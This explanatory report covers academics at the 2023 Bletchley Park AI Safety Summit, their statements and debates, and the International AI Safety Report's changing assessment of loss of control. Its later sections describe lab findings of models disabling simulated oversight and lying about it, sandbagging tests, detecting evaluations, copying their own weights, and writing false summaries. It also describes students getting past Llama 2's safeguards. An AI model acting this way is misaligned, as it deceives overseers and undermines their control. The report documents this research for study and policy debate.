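# Academics and universities invited to the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

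## The published list and the academics known to have attended

The UK government hosted the AI Safety Summit, the first international summit on the subject, at Bletchley Park in Milton Keynes on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit focused on frontier AI, its term for highly capable general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Summit*, all 28 governments present and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of such models and on cooperation to address them.

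Delegates considered misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, for example in a cyberattack or in designing a weapon. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Delegates also wanted governments to tackle, with the same urgency, harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, privacy breaches and unfair automated decisions. Much of the argument over who should have been at Bletchley Park was about how much weight these present harms deserve.

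### What the list contains

The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), is dated 31 October, the day before the summit opened. It names organisations but not individuals, and has 46 entries under "Academia and civil society".

Seventeen of the 46 are universities or parts of universities. Oxford has three entries (the university itself, the Oxford Internet Institute and the Blavatnik School of Government) and Stanford has two ("Stanford University" and "Stanford Cyber Policy Institute"). Harvard appears through its Berkman Center for Internet & Society and ETH Zurich through its AI Center. The others are Columbia, Berkeley, Southern California, Virginia, Montréal, University College Cork, Birmingham, Liverpool John Moores, the National University of Singapore and the National University of Córdoba in Argentina. That makes 14 universities, six of them American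 and three British.

Six more entries are research institutes or academies: Mila (the AI institute in Montréal), the Alan Turing Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, the Royal Society and the British Academy. These bring the number of academic entries to 23, exactly half of the category. Think tanks, charities, funders and campaign groups make up most of the rest.

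Some organisations on the list are hard to classify as academic or non-academic. Responsible AI UK is a research programme run by university academics, so whether it counts as academic depends on how strict the count is. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency is a public body that funds research. Its chair, Matt Clifford, was also one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit.

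The published list does not include Cambridge, Imperial College, University College London or Edinburgh, nor, outside Britain, MIT or Toronto. It includes no university in mainland China, India, Japan or Africa. People from those places could still have attended under another affiliation. Smith (2023), writing as president of the Royal Society, mentions that he joined Fellows of the Society at the summit but does not name them, and a Fellow may work at any university.

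Delegations were probably tiny. The full list also has 27 foreign governments, seven multilateral bodies and 40 companies and industry groups, which brings it to 120 organisations. The host said about 150 representatives attended over the two days. If every organisation on the list attended, at least 90 or so must have sent only one person.

### Who was there

A university's presence on the list does not show which of its academics attended. Helen Margetts, a political scientist at the Oxford Internet Institute, was at the summit. In an essay about the summit, at least one delegate cited her colleague Sandra Wachter as a sceptic of extreme risk scenarios, but that does not show that Wachter attended. Academics from listed institutions who commented that week did not necessarily attend either.

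The best evidence is a delegate's own account, *Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit*, in which Margetts (2023) describes the first day and calls herself "one of the very few academics attending the actual Summit". She also directs a programme at the Alan Turing Institute, so she could account for two entries on the list. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also attended the first day, according to the note on his Blavatnik School of Government essay, *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*.

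*Beyond ChatGPT* (McQuiston, 2023) interviews Adam Russell, an anthropologist who directs the AI division of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. He attended the first day and sat on panels about loss of control and the role of scientists. He would not say who else was there because the summit ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. The rule is one reason the public record of individual delegates is so thin.

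Two academics are on record as attending because they chaired sessions. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the roundtable on unpredictable advances in capability, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the one on the integration of frontier AI into society. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) names both. The sessions were closed, but the chairs reported back in a livestream at the end of the day, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* quotes Zeng responding to that morning's announcements.

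Schaake chaired her roundtable for the "Stanford Cyber Policy Institute", as the list words it. On the same day she signed a statement as a member of Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, which is not on the list. Neither document identifies a delegate for the list's separate entry "Stanford University".

That statement, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), is also evidence that three other academics attended, since its signatories describe themselves as participants in the summit. They are the sociologist Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, Camille François of Columbia's Institute for Global Politics, and Deborah Raji, who listed her affiliations as Berkeley and the Mozilla Foundation. Responsible AI UK signed as an organisation, without naming its delegate. A signature is weaker evidence than a first-hand account,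 but the organisers could easily have corrected a false claim of attendance.

The documents don't confirm that the two most famous academics linked to the summit, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, attended, though it would be surprising if either had stayed away. Bengio, the Turing Award winner who founded Mila and teaches at the Université de Montréal, has both institutions on the list. The chair's summary announces that he will lead a scientific report, but not that he was present. Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist (not to be confused with Adam Russell), was billed to speak on the eve of the summit at Wilton Hall, right outside Bletchley Park, in Existential Risk Observatory and Conjecture's *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell*. His statement to the US Senate that December describes a demonstration at the summit, which suggests he was inside but doesn't prove it.

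| Person | Institution | Evidence | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Margetts | Oxford Internet Institute; Alan Turing Institute | First-hand account by Margetts | Confirmed, first day |
| Ciaran Martin | Blavatnik School of Government, Oxford | Author's note from the Blavatnik School of Government | Confirmed, first day |
| Adrian Smith | Royal Society | First-hand account by Smith | Confirmed |
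| Adam Russell | University of Southern California | Interview with McQuiston; photograph of his panel | Confirmed, first day |
| Yi Zeng | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Chaired a roundtable, according to the UK government | Confirmed, first day |
| Marietje Schaake | Stanford | Chaired a roundtable, according to the UK government; signed the communiqué | Confirmed, first day |
| Alondra Nelson | Institute for Advanced Study | Signed the Ada Lovelace Institute communiqué as a participant | Confirmed by signature |
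| Camille François | Columbia University | Signed the same communiqué | Confirmed by signature |
| Deborah Raji | University of California, Berkeley; Mozilla Foundation | Signed the same communiqué | Confirmed by signature |
| Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal; Mila | Appointed at the summit to lead a report, according to the UK government | Likely, not confirmed |
| Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley | Billed for an event next door on the eve; later described a demonstration at the summit | Likely, not confirmed |
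| | Harvard, Virginia, ETH AI Center, Cork, Birmingham, Liverpool John Moores, Singapore, Córdoba | Entry on the list only | |

The confirmed names cover six of the 17 university entries. Most of these academics study technology's effects on society, law or security, and few build or test AI models. This pattern may reflect who writes blog posts and signs statements more than who was invited.

### How the organisers chose the guests

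Some weeks before the summit, Clifford wrote on X that there would be around 100 guests, which meant "making very tough decisions about invitations", according to the technology news site UKTN (*AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*). He gave the small venue and the wish for a focused meeting as his reasons. His criterion for companies was that they be building the most powerful models, but UKTN reported no comparable criterion for academics.

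Just over a week before the summit, the government had still not released a list of attendees. Viscount Camrose, the minister responsible for AI policy, conceded in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* that the limit on numbers was a "downside of Bletchley Park", but said it had forced discipline on the guest list and agenda. The Citizens, a democracy and data rights campaign group, pressed the department for names. Officials replied that they did not confirm attendees so far in advance and that this was normal for such summits, according to Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government’s AI Summit*.

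Critics objected to the guest list as well as the secrecy. In its *AI Summit Press Release* (2023), The Citizens accused the organisers of inviting people with business conflicts of interest and followers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, while "sidelining the UK's academic prowess in the field of AI". On 30 October, trade unions, human rights groups and academics sent the Prime Minister an open letter protesting at the exclusion of civil society. The letter appears in Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023).

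The criticism about British academia is partly right. Britain and the United States each had eight of the 23 academic entries, but five of Britain's went to Oxford and to national academies, and eight is a small number on a list of 120. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 20 American organisations among the 40 industry entries.

Some of the summit's critics were also invited to it. The AI Now Institute and Mozilla backed the open letter, and a day later the AI Now Institute and the Mozilla Foundation were on the list. In The Citizens' press release, Schaake criticised the narrow choice of experts, and she then chaired a roundtable. The participants who signed the communiqué complained that the organisers had invited only a small subset of civil society.

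A week after the summit, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee put the point to Clifford and to Emran Mian, the senior civil servant for digital technology. Mian replied that the supposed split between campaigners worried about the present and technical experts worried about the future had been "massively oversold", and that the civil society groups on the list fitted neither type (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). The list partly supports him, since it includes both the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep advanced systems under control.

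Mian also pointed to the events outside the summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a separate page with the same title as the list, records 24 of these events, with partners including the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK. Hundreds of people took part, and UK ministers came to most of them. Smith regarded the Royal Society's meeting as a real contribution because it brought scientists and ministers together to identify near-term risks and, he says, fed into the discussions at Bletchley Park.

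These events counter the charge that the government listened to nobody else, but they were a poor substitute for a seat at the summit. Margetts, who had one, valued the private conversations she could have with so many senior people from governments and companies in one place. The size of the house can explain why there were few guests, but not why Oxford had three entries and Cambridge none. The limit on numbers was also not very firm if about 150 people came.

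Attendance was even more restricted on the second day. Clifford told the committee that the day had a separate invitation list, with nine AI developers on it. Like-minded governments met the companies in one session, and ministers from all 28 countries met in another. Some civil society representatives also took part that day. The AI Now Institute describes its director, Amba Kak, as one of three "at the summit table", which probably refers to the second day. Margetts, Martin and Adam Russell all say they attended on the first day.

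### The promised list of names

In November 2023 a member of Parliament asked the government to publish the invitation and attendance lists. Saqib Bhatti, a minister in the technology department, answered on 28 November by pointing to the list of organisations "which attended", according to Parallel Parliament's copy of the written answer, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). In January 2024 the government was asked for the names of people. In his answer of 24 January, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2024), Bhatti described the same list more carefully, as organisations that had confirmed beforehand that they would attend. He promised a more detailed list "in due course" and said the department was making sure it complied with data protection law.

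The promised fuller list was never added to the page that carries the original. That page has changed since the promise, as it now has a banner marking it as a publication of the Sunak government, which left office in July 2024. However, its last listed update is still 31 October 2023, and it still names no people. A separate release is possible, but there is no sign of one. For the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the UK government published a participants list together with the programme in *AI Seoul Summit programme* (2024).

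## What the academics said around the summit in October and November 2023

The Chatham House Rule conceals the names of many delegates and most of what they said. The remaining sources are the statements academics signed, the government's summaries of the discussions, and what participants chose to say about their own views. The summaries need the most careful reading because each condenses a conversation among about 35 people, few of whom can have been academics.

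### The Ditchley Park statement and the treaty letter

In October 2023 Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, computer scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The group met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, and released a joint statement on 31 October, the day before the summit. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Russell founded and heads, published the full text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Zeng was among the 19 signatories. Only five signatories came from universities and institutes on the confirmed-attendee list. Seven of the other 14 were at Tsinghua, Toronto, MIT or Princeton, which were not on the list.

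The signatories wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. They based this conclusion on several dangers taken together. People could already get round developers' safety filters easily, and frontier models might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. Future systems might escape human control, and even systems that did what their designers intended could destabilise existing institutions. The Chinese text is firmer, with "will" where the English has "may". Neither version gives a probability or explains the timescale, so the statement is good evidence of what these scientists feared but a weak argument for it.

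The signatories wanted governments to require registration of every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and independent audits of frontier developers' security and the safety of their models. They also wanted clear red lines, meaning behaviours or capabilities that an AI system must never show, but did not say what these should be. Operators would have to immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. Before releasing a model, and during training for the most advanced ones, developers would have to satisfy regulators that it would not cross those lines. The signatories also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion.

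Bengio also wanted developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying" their systems. Russell agreed: "if they cannot do that, they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Bengio thought that nobody yet knew how to meet this standard. In an on-the-record discussion at Chatham House, a London think tank, a week before the summit, he said that researchers did not know how to build an AI system that would reliably behave as intended, and that he did not expect them to solve the problem within a year or so.

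At the same event he said a government could start by registering the largest models and tracking the computing power needed to train them. He thought this was feasible because only about three companies could make the necessary chips and fewer than a handful could train such systems. The government could then withdraw the licence of any system that proved unsafe. He doubted that it could simply order companies to spend 30% of their effort on safety, and preferred to "scare them into doing it" by strengthening their legal liability for harm. The one-third figure in the Ditchley Park statement is therefore best read as an appeal to the companies.

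Bengio and Zeng also signed the open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty*, according to Content Engine's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), a copy of the organisers' press release. The letter proposed an international limit on the computing power used to train any one model, with the limit falling as algorithms improved. It also proposed a shared safety laboratory modelled on CERN (the European particle physics centre), access to models kept within estimated safe limits, and a commission to monitor compliance.

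The letter's limit on computing power goes further than the registration in the Ditchley Park statement, because it would stop anyone from training a model above the limit, not just let a government see who is training one. Bengio's own comment in the press release was milder than the letter. He wrote that companies building frontier systems above some level of computing power should have to show that those systems are safe, and he did not mention a ceiling.

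### Four of the roundtables

The UK government published summaries of all eight roundtables held on the first day, issuing them as host of the summit and not as British policy. It discussed the points with each chair beforehand, so a summary may lean towards its chair's views. Each table had 35 delegates, according to Margetts, and they included officials and company staff as well as academics, so the summaries cannot be taken as the views of the academics as a group.

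Zeng's group, which discussed unpredictable advances, agreed that frontier models could already do far more than many people had predicted a few years earlier, and that further surprises were very likely as investment grew. Developers can also connect models to other systems, which makes it hard to predict before release everything a model might do. Zeng had made a similar point when he signed the treaty letter, writing that models "can evolve in unpredicted ways". The group wanted rigorous testing in secure conditions and did not think the promised benefits justified rushing it. It was particularly concerned about open models, which anyone can download. These help researchers and make the technology more transparent, but nobody can withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous.

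Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, chaired the group on loss of control, which presumably included Adam Russell. The group considered current systems fairly easy to control because they needed human prompting, generally failed at long-term planning and could do little in the real world. It concluded that current models posed no existential risk, and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control. But it did not think there was enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models. The group thought greater restrictions might be suitable in the near term, and perhaps even a pause in some aspects of frontier development. It said these measures would work only if governments could stop bad actors from evading them.

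Schaake's group, which discussed the integration of frontier AI into society, held that frontier models already known at the time posed societal risks that were "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Its members wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property applied to AI, to use public procurement to set standards, and to include citizens on advisory boards. They also wanted evaluations to continue after a model's release and to measure its effects on society in the settings where people use it.

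The word "existential" had two meanings on the same day. Teo's group used it about the fate of humanity and models that did not yet exist, while Schaake's used it about the survival of democracy and rights under pressure from models already in use. The two meanings were easy to confuse. DW's *AI* (2023) introduces its subject as a debate over "existential risks", but the passage on existential threats that it quotes from the government's summaries comes from Schaake's group. A week later, Schaake used the word in the other sense when she spoke of an "existential risk camp" that some people feared had too much influence on the summit.

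The last of the four groups, under Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, discussed what scientists should do. It was the most critical of the technology itself. Its summary begins "Current models are not the answer", and the group asked for research on new designs that would be safe from the start, with off switches that nobody could remove. It wanted scientists to design the safety tests and vendors to carry the burden of proving safety. Its position on the burden of proof was consistent with the views of Bengio and Stuart Russell. The group also wanted social scientists involved in the work, and warned against the concentration of power that had come with the internet.

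### The case for dealing with present harms first

Also on 1 November, some of the civil society participants issued the communiqué published by the Ada Lovelace Institute. Nelson, François, Raji and Schaake were among its 12 signatories. The signatories began with systems that had little to do with frontier AI, such as software that influences workers' pay, automated decisions on social benefits, and biometric checks on migrants. They wrote that a decade of evidence already showed that AI systems could cause discrimination, security and privacy lapses, and harm to competition. They therefore wanted governments to first enforce existing laws, then add new ones where necessary, including compulsory independent testing, legal liability and routes to redress.

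The signatories did not dismiss future risks from frontier models, but argued that society would be badly prepared for them without the laws and institutions to handle present harms.

The signatories set three priorities for any new international effort. Researchers should study AI systems where people use them, not just in the laboratory, and should ask whether AI is the right tool for a task. Research meant to inform policy should be independent of industry, because companies "cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework". Governments should not wait for more research before requiring basic protections such as transparency and testing. The signatories also objected to treating a narrow section of the AI industry as the main experts on AI, which they thought would concentrate power further.

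Schaake was more positive a week later in *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together*. She had heard worries beforehand that the organisers were focusing too much on existential risk, but found that the programme left plenty of room for known, current risks. The threats to democracy she meant were disinformation, which generative AI could worsen, and the difficulty of governing such powerful and opaque companies. She was surprised that job losses had hardly come up.

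### How participants and their colleagues judged the summit

Most of the academics who attended the summit and wrote about it shared some of the communiqué's concerns, but they judged the event more favourably. Margetts had expected less of the summit because of its narrow focus on existential risk, and she disliked the repeated claim in the plenary sessions that "science fiction has become science fact", but she still felt the day was important. She found broad agreement on international cooperation and, less explicitly, on common standards for measuring and testing models, although delegates proposed at least eight organisations to take the lead. She wrote that researchers should study how likely existential risk was and what its effects would be, whatever anyone thought of it.

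Smith was more wary of the subject. He acknowledged that some of the Royal Society's own Fellows had warned about existential risk, but thought the hype might distract from problems already known to need attention, including privacy, biased decision-making tools and misinformation. He gave an example of misinformation from the Society's meeting the week before, where postgraduate students in health and climate science had tried to get round the safeguards of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Within a few hours they had it producing false scientific information about climate change and COVID-19. The exercise did not show that anyone would believe the results, but it used an existing model and so required no assumptions about future ones.

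In his interview with McQuiston, Adam Russell rejected the choice between present and future risks as a "false dichotomy", and was pleased to hear other participants beginning to do the same. He said he was more concerned that companies develop and release models at the speed of engineering, while researchers characterise the risks at the much slower speed of science. He compared AI safety to the early days of chemistry, before the periodic table, when people threw things together to see what would happen.

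The two members of the Montréal delegation looked mainly to governments to address AI's risks. India Education Diary's *Researchers Uncover Promising Advancements in Enhancing AI Safety* (2023) names Bengio and the health law scholar Catherine Régis as participants. Before leaving for Britain, Régis said that international measures would matter most because AI was eroding boundaries. She mentioned democratic institutions, human rights violations and cyberattacks. DW interviewed Bengio and describes him as giving evidence and advice at the summit, which strongly suggests that he attended. He called the summit a "historic moment" because governments were starting to take the risks seriously. When asked what kept him awake at night, he named the fragility of democracy.

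The University of Oxford's *Expert comment* collects reactions to the summit from Oxford academics who are not known to have attended. They disagreed sharply about the result. Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, thought the summit seemed "more like a step in the wrong direction". He argued that researchers had spent a decade finding technical and policy answers to the risks of existing systems, and that the organisers were in effect ignoring that work by defining safety around long-term existential risk, cybersecurity and terrorism. He saw no reason to delay hard regulation of harms that were already well understood.

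Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, praised the summit's concrete results, including the new safety institutes, the presence of China and Bengio's appointment to lead a scientific report. He thought the most important achievement was probably the agreement on the security risks of AI alongside other important risks to society. He also valued the recognition that governments must monitor the development of models as well as their release. But he conceded that the summit had produced no agreed path to international standards or oversight.

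Mittelstadt and Trager were partly answering different questions. Mittelstadt compared the summit with the regulation that governments could already have introduced, while Trager compared it with earlier international cooperation. Both can be right, because the summit produced no binding rules but was the first meeting to bring China and the United States together on this subject at that level.

### How far the two sides disagreed

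The Ditchley Park signatories and the communiqué signatories both wanted binding rules and independent evaluation, and neither group trusted companies to judge their own products. On the summit's second day, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which signed the communiqué, took a position close to Bengio's and Russell's. She said in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak* that companies should not release AI systems widely until they had shown that they had sufficiently dealt with the risks. At Chatham House, Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute said that she and Bengio would probably "say a lot of the same things" about the outcomes they wanted, despite framing the risks differently.

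There was some overlap in personnel, since Responsible AI UK signed the communiqué and its policy lead, Sana Khareghani of King's College London, had signed the Ditchley Park statement. Bengio worried about both meanings of "existential". He warned at Chatham House that powerful AI could concentrate economic, political or military power until it threatened democracy. In a later interview with the journalist Garrison Lovely, he too called it a false choice to pick between AI safety and AI ethics, the field most concerned with present harms.

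The two programmes would cover different systems, though. A registration scheme for models above a capability threshold would not apply to a simple program that wrongly refuses someone's benefits. The independent testing proposed in the communiqué would apply to both that program and frontier models, but the signatories did not ask for red lines or the power to shut down every copy of a model. A government could adopt both programmes without contradiction, and adopting only one would leave gaps.

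Martin, who attended the first day, thought the real dispute was about how to divide limited effort. In his essay for the Blavatnik School of Government, he described a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" at the summit among optimists, people alarmed about existential risk, and a middle group that included him. The middle group saw AI as a set of useful technologies with many separate, manageable problems. He accepted that even the wildest optimist would want someone to monitor existential risk. But he recalled that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, while giving too little attention to the flawed software behind everyday data theft and disruption.

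His example shows that a feared catastrophe can draw effort away from ordinary harms, but not that this was happening with AI in 2023 or that the new fear was equally mistaken. In Britain, at least, rules for frontier models were not displacing rules for present harms, because Sunak thought it too early to legislate on AI at all. The fear could more plausibly have diverted attention and research money, and Mittelstadt's complaint is strongest there.

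Academics also disagreed about whether AI posed a risk on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Barry O'Sullivan, an AI researcher at University College Cork, dismissed the comparison as "irresponsible scaremongering". His university was on the list, but nothing shows that he attended. According to The Irish Times' *UK steps up effort to secure global co-operation on AI* (2023), he pointed out that superhuman AI did not exist yet and named climate change, global poverty and human rights as the risks on that scale. He did take autonomous weapons and drone swarms seriously.

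The Ditchley Park statement was about the coming decades, so the fact that superhuman AI did not yet exist is a weak objection to it. Just after the summit, *'Relax': People's worst fears about AI are 'not going to happen'* (Wilson, 2023) reported a stronger argument from O'Sullivan, that existing systems gave only an illusion of intelligence and understood the world less well than a cat or dog. If he was right, and if further development was not going to change this, loss of control was a remote prospect. Bengio, by contrast, told DW that the next generation of systems, due in 2024, could already be very dangerous.

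## The scientific report that Yoshua Bengio was asked to lead

O'Sullivan and Bengio could disagree so widely partly because nobody had yet gathered the evidence on frontier AI in one place. On 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit, the countries present agreed to support a "State of the Science" report that would do this. The UK government commissioned Bengio to chair it. The report is now called the *International AI Safety Report*.

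### The mandate and who controls the text

The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report* (2023) set out a narrow mandate. Bengio and a group of leading AI academics would summarise the best existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI and identify priorities for new research, but would make no policy or regulatory recommendations. A panel of country representatives would advise them.

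The detailed rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Bengio appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, and makes the final decisions on scope, content and wording. Each participating country nominates a member of the Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. Bengio and the secretariat try to reach consensus among the panel's members. If they fail, Bengio decides, so governments cannot veto the text. Members who still disagree can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix.

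*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) aims not to recommend policy, on the grounds that policymakers must weigh AI's opportunities against its risks and judge how much caution to show while the risks are ambiguous. This neutrality probably also made it easier for governments with very different approaches to regulation to back the same report. But it prevented Bengio from using the report to call for the red lines and spending targets he had supported at Ditchley Park. Even so, this first, interim edition ends with a very general recommendation, arguing that the precautionary principle implies an urgent need to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks.

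### The comparison with the climate panel

In 2023 Trager compared the planned report to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. The UK government also named the IPCC as an inspiration for the report's guiding principles. The comparison fits the basic task, since both review published research and leave policy to governments.

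The comparison with the IPCC works less well for the politics. Nearly 200 member governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which makes it hard for any of them to disown the findings later. Bengio's panel has members from about 30 countries, but the report does not need their approval. This protects the scientists from governments that want softer wording, but it also leaves governments freer to ignore the result. Governments can also leave the panel. The United States had a nominee in the first two editions and still had one in July 2025, according to the member list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. It is not among the 29 countries on the panel for the 2026 edition.

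Bengio's team produced the first edition of its report in six months, whereas a full IPCC assessment takes several years. The IPCC also uses a fixed scale to rate how likely and how certain its findings are. On the most disputed questions, Bengio's report usually describes experts' differing views, which gives a government much less to plan with.

Trager's own institute, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, later tried to combine the two models. Its *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), which gave advice on a separate UN scientific panel on AI, recommended an annual report, with shorter reports every six months. An advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. Bengio's rules already handle dissent in a similar way.

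### Loss of control from edition to edition

The interim edition of May 2024, with 75 contributors, reached much the same position as Teo's roundtable at the summit. It was mainly concerned with advanced AI agents, which plan and act towards goals with little human involvement. Experts broadly agreed that existing systems were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of loss of control. They disagreed about future systems. Some considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and some thought it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. They had no agreed method for estimating how likely it was.

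Much of the evidence at this stage was mathematical. In mathematical models, many idealised agents that plan well enough will gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help them achieve their goals. But most of this research assumes that the agent's goal is chosen at random, whereas developers can strongly influence the goals a real system learns. According to the report, experiments supported these results only weakly. For example, language models changed their stated views to match those of the user, and some AI systems learned to create false beliefs in others, without being told to, because this helped them achieve a goal.

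The UK government (2025) published the first full edition, with 96 contributors, on 29 January 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) again described a broad consensus that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but its account of the disagreement changed slightly. Experts in the middle group now saw a "modest-likelihood" risk instead of a low-likelihood one, and the question covered the next several years. Neither edition gives the number of experts who hold each view, so the new wording may reflect editing more than a change of opinion.

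The report also cited new evidence from tests of the o1 model that OpenAI had commissioned. One of the research organisations involved reported that o1 had the basic capabilities for simple scheming, which means pursuing goals by evading human oversight. The report described overall progress towards such capabilities as modest. It added that capability was not enough, since a system would also have to use it against people's wishes. This could happen because someone instructed it to, or because its training had gone wrong. In one experiment, people with limited time rated a model's summaries of texts, and the model learned from their feedback to write summaries that were increasingly convincing but false. Some included invented quotations that the raters believed.

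The writers thought it unlikely that systems would become capable of escaping control within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case they could not rule it out. They finished writing on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI announced test results for a much stronger model, o3. Bengio added a note saying that o3's results were a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. He warned that AI had gained capabilities since the writers assessed the risks, and that this might affect several of those risks, including loss of control.

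Two shorter updates followed in late 2025. In October, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that some models could, under certain conditions, detect that they were being tested and behave differently. This matters for loss of control because developers rely on tests to find out whether a model is safe. A few studies had found that models could mislead evaluators, for example by underperforming. But most of the evidence came from laboratories, and other research suggested that the models were not yet good enough at this to cause harm in use. In the November update, on safeguards, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported that researchers were still working on ways to keep human control over more autonomous systems, but that there were important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards worked in the real world.

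The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026 and had over 100 contributors, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that current systems showed "early signs of relevant capabilities", though not at levels that would enable loss of control. They defined loss of control more strictly, as a situation in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They also gave more weight to where people use AI systems, because a system that can run code on cloud computers has more opportunity to cause harm than a customer service chatbot.

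The change in wording followed laboratory experiments. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Other models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. In one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) to new servers.

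The writers found these results concerning but limited. The models usually failed in basic ways or researchers caught them, and a real loss of control would require several such abilities to work together over a long period. At the time, agents reliably failed on longer tasks, although the length of task they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. These limits are less reassuring now that agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

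At the launch, Bengio told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". This slightly overstates the change, because the earlier editions already included some experimental evidence. The 2026 edition is more cautious, and says there was still not enough evidence to tell whether such behaviour would grow into a loss of control as systems improved.

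Their account of expert opinion became less informative. They described only two groups, experts who considered loss of control implausible and experts who considered it likely enough to merit attention because of its severity. The second group could include people who expect a catastrophe and people who see a small risk worth preparing for. But the writers explained more clearly why experts disagree. Experts have different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave and how people will deploy them.

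### Other academics from the summit

Stuart Russell, Margetts, Nelson, Schaake and Gopal Ramchurn of Responsible AI UK were senior advisers to all three editions and both updates, as were Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from the Ditchley Park group. Senior advisers guide the writers and review drafts but do not have the final say.

Zeng was China's nominee to the advisory panel for the first two editions, and was still on the member list in July 2025. The 2026 edition lists the panel's countries but not its members. McLean, who had chaired the roundtable on the role of scientists, was the UK's nominee for the interim edition. Raji was the only confirmed academic attendee to join the writing group, and worked on the first two editions but not the third.

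The contributors therefore came from both sides of the 2023 dispute. Nelson, Schaake and Raji had signed the communiqué that put present harms first, as had Ramchurn's organisation, while Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang and Zeng had signed the Ditchley Park statement. By taking part, they showed that they thought a shared review of the evidence was worth their time, but not that they agreed about the risks. In the first two editions, the contributors wrote that they continued to disagree on questions "minor and major", and every edition states that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor. The lists of names do not show whose comments changed the text.

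### Criticism of the report

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the advisory panel, was one of the most specific critics. He thought the interim edition was too negative in tone and might lead policymakers to believe the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted later editions to cover AI's effects on education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission. Bengio printed these objections in an appendix. He acknowledged elsewhere in the edition that it omitted many important issues or discussed them only briefly because of the short timetable, and suggested more detail on global inequality in AI and on the environment.

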